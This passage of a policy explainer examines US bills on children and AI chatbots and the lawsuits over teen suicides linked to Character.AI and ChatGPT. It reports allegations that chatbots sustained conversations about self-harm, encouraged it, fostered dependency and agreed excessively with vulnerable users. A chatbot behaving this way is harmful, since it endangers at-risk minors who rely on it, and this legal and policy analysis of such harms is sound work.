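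The Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August 2026. According to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources, and notify parents if the child had a family account. Parents would therefore receive alerts only if they had chosen closer supervision or their child was under 13. The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and conservative groups such as Concerned Women for America, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

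At the same meeting, the committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long chatbots can keep and use memories of minors. The committee removed the bill's private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

### The CHAT Act 2.0

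Husted and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the CHAT Act 2.0 on 29 July 2026. *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), from Senator Husted's office, presents the bill as an update that matches the rules to the risk and addresses industry concerns by excluding customer-service and video game bots.

The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* would require companies to take reasonable measures against chatbots that encourage self-harm, have sexual conversations with minors, create emotional dependency or simulate romance with a minor. This fills the largest gap in the first bill. Further rules depend on the kind of chatbot:

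- Educational chatbots, such as tutors, would have to remind minors at least every three hours that they are not human.
- Companion chatbots would have to give that reminder every hour and suggest a break every 90 minutes. They could not remember earlier conversations with a minor, except as needed to comply with the law.
- Health chatbots, which people use for mental health treatment or "quasi-therapeutic support", would be open to minors only under the supervision of a licensed professional.

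The memory rule might end the typical companion chatbot for minors without banning it by name, because a child can hardly sustain a friendship with a character that forgets them after each conversation.

The boundary between companion and health chatbots is less clear. A chatbot falls into the health category if people "reasonably" use it for quasi-therapeutic support, and many lonely teenagers use companions for similar support. A company might have to bar teenagers who lack professional supervision. Both kinds of chatbot would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services without offering any "de-escalation" themselves. This could prevent chatbots from acting as therapists, but a company might respond by ending the conversation when a child most needs a calm reply.

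Parents have a weaker role than in the first bill. The company must collect a parent's contact details, offer parental controls and send alerts about suicidal thoughts, but the parent doesn't have to approve the account. The minor can supply the contact details, and the bill doesn't require the company to check them, so a teenager could enter a friend's email address. The bill requires verifiable consent only for selling or sharing a minor's data.

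| | CHAT Act | CHATBOT Act as introduced | CHAT Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Companions | General assistants and companions | Educational, companion and health chatbots |
| Age check | Verification of every user | No mandatory check | Age assurance that includes date of birth |
| Parent's permission | Consent for all minors | Family account under 13, consent from 13 to 17 | Contact details only |
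| Access to conversations | No rule | Full record in a family account | Controls to "monitor and limit" use |
| Alert about suicidal thoughts | Immediate | No rule, though the committee later added one for family accounts | "Without unreasonable delay" |

The Commerce Committee did not vote on either version of the CHAT Act at its August meeting.

### The House bill and the dispute over a duty of care

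The House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. It combines a dozen measures on topics including social media, games and private messages, and would require parental controls for AI chatbots. Shortly before the vote, negotiators removed language requiring verifiable parental consent for safeguards and parental tools, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). They also changed the bill to let states pass stricter laws.

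The two chambers are divided over the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill about online platforms, and their disagreement has little to do with chatbots. The Senate version, sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It would cover harms including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version, which is part of the KIDS Act, would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drugs.

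Blackburn said that without the duty of care, companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children". Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that the House version would let social media companies get lawsuits against them dismissed. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House deal, replied that states could still enact their own duty of care. That would do less for families in states that don't enact one.

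Opponents of the duty say platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid liability for a user's anxiety or depression. Senator Markey supports regulating chatbots but fears officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ young people (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). The risk depends partly on who enforces the law, which is why Markey pointed to the current FTC's treatment of transgender children.

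The Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, along with the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill to study AI toys. On 30 September, KOSA's supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that its "unprecedented duty of care" would stifle protected speech. The Senate then left Washington until after the midterm elections, according to Ibrahim (2026) in the opinion piece *Rand Paul Was Right To Block the Senate's Attempt To Censor*.

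The Senate had passed an earlier version of KOSA 91–3 in the previous Congress, so Paul's objection did not show that the bill lacked votes. But without unanimous consent, Senate leaders would have to find time for debate and a recorded vote, and the House would still have to accept the duty of care. The chatbot bills face the same shortage of time, even where nobody strongly opposes their text.

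### The preemption bargain and state laws

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal with key senators, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in exchange, pass KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn led the drafting.

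If federal law displaced, or preempted, state laws on companion chatbots, children could lose protections they already have in exchange for a bill that mainly concerns social media. Roll Call described the package as preempting state AI laws only in some subject areas, so its effect would depend on the final wording. Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules. The KIDS Act and the CHATBOT Act, by contrast, would both let states protect children more strictly.

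States have moved faster than Congress, which had enacted none of these chatbot bills by mid-November 2026. California has enacted two laws, SB 243 and SB 1119. In 2025, New York passed a law on companion chatbots and Utah passed one on mental health chatbots. Other states have probably passed chatbot laws too, because *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly acting on their own. The exact total depends on whether one counts laws that only require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI.

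### The end of this Congress

A bill can still pass late in the session as part of a larger one, and the annual defense bill is the usual candidate. But Mollenkamp did not mention a chatbot bill among the measures that senators hoped in mid-November to add to it.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it starts over. The House would have to vote on the KIDS Act again, and the Commerce Committee's approval of the CHATBOT Act would no longer count.

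## The AI LEAD Act: letting injured users sue

Unlike the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would let families sue chatbot companies. It would give adults the same right. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, which does not appear to have voted on it. Durbin retires in January 2027, so the bill would need a new lead Democratic sponsor if Hawley reintroduced it.

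### What current law leaves open

Families can already sue chatbot companies under state law, and dozens have. Their chances depend heavily on three questions that courts have not settled.

One question is whether a chatbot is a product. In most states, the maker of a defective product is strictly liable for injuries, even if it was careful. A service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. If courts treat chatbots as products, they will apply a body of law that some consider "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). But courts have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. A chatbot's reply resembles a page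 of that book, but the software behind it also has features that engineers choose, such as its memory and safety filters.

Another question is whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. If they are, a company can argue that the First Amendment limits damages for them, much as it limits a ban on companions.

The third is Section 230, a 1996 law under which a website is generally not liable for what its users post. The law protects a company only for information that someone else provided, not for material the company helped create or develop. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of them. The company could argue that the model builds its replies from users' prompts and other people's writing. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when it composes new advice for a suicidal teenager.

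Even social media companies, which do carry other people's posts, have been losing on the Section 230 defense when plaintiffs challenge a platform's design. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defense and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial. In March 2026, state courts in California and New Mexico issued verdicts against prominent social media companies for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

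The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle only whether AI systems are products, by treating every one as a "covered product". According to one of its findings, the bill sets liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress can't decide by a finding what the Constitution protects. Companies could also still try to use Section 230 as a defense, because the bill doesn't mention it.

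### Whom people could sue, and on what grounds

The bill lets an injured person sue a developer on four grounds. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. On each ground, the person must also show that the failure or defect caused the harm.

| Ground | What the injured person must prove | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system | A chatbot keeps up a conversation about self-harm that it could have ended |
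| Missing warnings | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and a reasonable warning would have reduced it | The company doesn't tell parents that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| Broken express warranty | A factual claim about the system was untrue | The company wrongly promises that an app is safe for 12-year-olds |
| Unreasonably dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | A companion encourages a child to self-harm, although the company took every precaution |

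"Design" includes the choice of training data, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A company therefore couldn't defeat a claim just by showing that no engineer planned the harmful reply.

A deployer is a person or company that uses or operates an AI system, such as a school that licenses a chatbot for its pupils. It is liable as a developer would be if it changes the system's purpose or function in a way the developer did not authorize and could not reasonably expect, or if it intentionally misuses the system and causes harm. It may also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the claims against a deployer that did nothing wrong.

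Developers don't have to warn about risks that are open and obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. People can sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, that period doesn't start until they turn 18, so someone harmed at 14 could sue until they turn 22. Bereaved parents suing over their own loss would probably have only the ordinary four years.

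Individuals, groups of victims in a class action, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. They could seek damages, court orders and legal costs. Only the US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount.

Before offering an AI system in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. The Attorney General would publish a register of these agents and could ask a court to stop developers that had not appointed one.

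### How a family's case might go

Suppose a 15-year-old spends months talking to a chatbot about suicide, then attempts it and survives with lasting injuries. The parents sue the developer on the teenager's behalf, claiming that it designed the chatbot carelessly.

Plaintiffs would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents against OpenAI includes such an argument. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it, OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that a safer design was technically possible. The company could answer that cutting off a suicidal teenager is also dangerous, and that referring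 the user to a hotline and continuing to talk was a reasonable choice. Experts would have to testify about which design protects more people. The family could avoid having to prove a reasonable alternative only if the court found the existing design "manifestly unreasonable".

Causation would probably be harder. The family must show that the design was more likely than not a cause of the attempt, though it need not be the only one, and that the connection was close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. OpenAI's reply to the Raines shows how a company might contest this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. A history of suicidal thoughts gives a jury another explanation,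 which the chat logs can't rule out. But it doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference, because a vulnerable user may be the one most affected by a bad reply.

The company might also deny that the harm was foreseeable. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be difficult to argue about a teenager who had typed out the plan. OpenAI has also blamed Adam's death partly on what it called his misuse of ChatGPT. Under the AI LEAD Act's fourth ground, misuse does not excuse a company that could reasonably have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee teenagers getting around a safeguard.

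The family might prefer the fourth ground anyway, because the bill attaches the safer-design requirement to the first. But the requirement applies to claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", and that wording fits the fourth ground better than the first. A company would argue that the family must prove a safer design under either ground, and courts would have to decide.

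### Garcia, Raine and the other lawsuits

Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI's parent company produced the most important early ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her claim that the app had a defective design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that the judge rejected a blanket argument about software and, as courts had done with social media, looked at how the product was designed and what it did. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about design flaws, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. At that stage the judge also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the design was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

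In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not publish the terms. The settlement spared the families years of litigation, but it also meant that no jury would decide Garcia's case and no appeals court would review the ruling in it.

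The Raines sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge could handle the issues they share. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took charge.

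In their request to group the cases, lawyers for the other families blamed design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, excessive agreement with the user, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. This focuses their claims on the software rather than any single reply, which helps them against defenses based on the First Amendment and Section 230.

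The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. There is no sign yet of a ruling on that point or a trial date for the Raines.

In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI while a state court considered a related case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The federal lawsuit is over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, and the state case is about the death of his mother, whom he had killed. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix,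 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Those accusations don't depend on the AI LEAD Act.

### What the bill would add

The bill would matter most in states whose courts refuse to treat software as a product. A family there could bring a product claim in federal court without having to persuade the court that software is one. Families in any state could recover their legal costs if they won, whereas the winning side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own. They would often have more time to sue. California and Florida, for example, generally allow only two years for a wrongful death claim.

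The bill would add less in California, where most of the known cases are. California law lets people prove a defect by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, without proving a safer design. The bill displaces state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states keep stronger protections, so the Raines could still rely on this test. To use the federal law as well, they would probably have to file another lawsuit, because it covers only cases that begin after enactment.

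The AI LEAD Act could also strengthen the other federal bills. In claims over careless design or missing warnings, the bill automatically treats an AI system that violates an applicable safety law as defective for the risk that law addresses. If Congress also passed the GUARD Act and courts considered it a product safety law, a family could use a violation of it as proof of a defect.

### Arguments for and against

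In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley argues that parents should be able to sue over AI, just as they can when a defective toy car injures their child. The comparison supports the principle of liability, but it makes these cases sound easier than they are, because a chatbot does harm through words and what the child then does, rather than directly, as a broken toy can.

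Supporters expect the threat of lawsuits to make companies design safer systems. Meetali Jain, founder of the Tech Justice Law Project, makes this argument in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Her organization and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also supports the bill, represent families suing chatbot companies, so they know the obstacles well but are not neutral. The approach requires no new regulator and no identity check on every user. It would also cover the 20-year-old whom Matthew Raine worried about.

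But courts act after someone has been hurt, and they are slow. The Raines are still waiting for a verdict after more than 15 months. The AI company Bria supports the bill because it wants clear standards for responsible development, but the bill mostly requires "reasonable" care and leaves judges and juries to decide what that means, so companies might get different answers in different courts.

The bill's breadth is its most serious weakness. It covers any software that makes or helps make predictions, recommendations or decisions using statistical or "other algorithmic" methods. That could include a navigation app, a lender's credit scoring or a spam filter. "Harm" includes physical, financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so someone who missed a job offer because of a faulty spam filter might have a claim. Supporters can reply that such a person would have to prove a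 defect and causation, which would defeat many weak cases, but companies would still have to pay lawyers to fight those cases. Congress could avoid much of this problem by limiting the bill to chatbots, or to physical and psychological injury.

Small developers would feel those costs most, and the bill doesn't exempt them. The rule on dismissing deployers gives some protection to a business that only licenses a chatbot, but a three-person company that builds its own companion app is a developer. Product liability law doesn't generally excuse small toymakers either, and a small company's chatbot can hurt a child as badly as a large one's. Developers who release models for others to modify face a harder problem, because changes they authorize in advance may not count as "substantial modification". The original developer could then remain responsible for a dangerous version that someone else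 made.

The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Companies can fairly object that they couldn't have designed or insured their products for a rule that did not exist. Congress may generally make civil laws retroactive if it does so clearly, as this bill does. Compensation for past injuries is also easier to justify than civil penalties for past conduct, since many companies already faced similar claims under state law. The sponsors could drop those penalties without reducing what families could recover.

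### Forced arbitration

A right to sue is of little use to a family whose contract with the company requires them to take disputes to arbitration instead of court, as many companies' terms of service do. A private arbitrator decides the case without a jury, usually confidentially and with very limited appeals. Other parents may never learn what the evidence showed, and the decision doesn't bind courts in later cases. Jane Doe said that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration.

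The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights, rule out "any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit liability. The $100 cap on liability in Doe's case would surely fail that test. An arbitration clause should fail too, because it rules out going to court, but the bill doesn't mention arbitration. That omission could matter, because a 1925 federal law generally makes arbitration agreements binding and the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it wants an exception. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the consumer law in the case referred to a "right to sue" and banned waivers of its protections.

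On 16 November 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill on arbitration. If a minor was harmed online, companies could not enforce arbitration agreements made before the dispute began. Families could go to court even if they had accepted such terms, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*. The bill grew out of complaints about the gaming platform Roblox. It should also help families suing chatbot companies over harm to minors, but it would not help young adults.

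At a hearing the next day, the law professor Myriam Gilles called a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "a right in name only", Mollenkamp reported. Gilles said that a 2022 law against forced arbitration in sexual assault cases had gaps, and that Roblox had argued the law covered only completed physical assaults and did not apply to platforms. Roblox replied that its position on arbitration did not reflect its safety record. That may be true, but public trials would make it easier for parents to judge that record.

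The two senators' measure on online abuse has a better chance of becoming law soon, because it is in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, and it would penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material. If a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, the measure would not help the family unless sexual exploitation was also involved.
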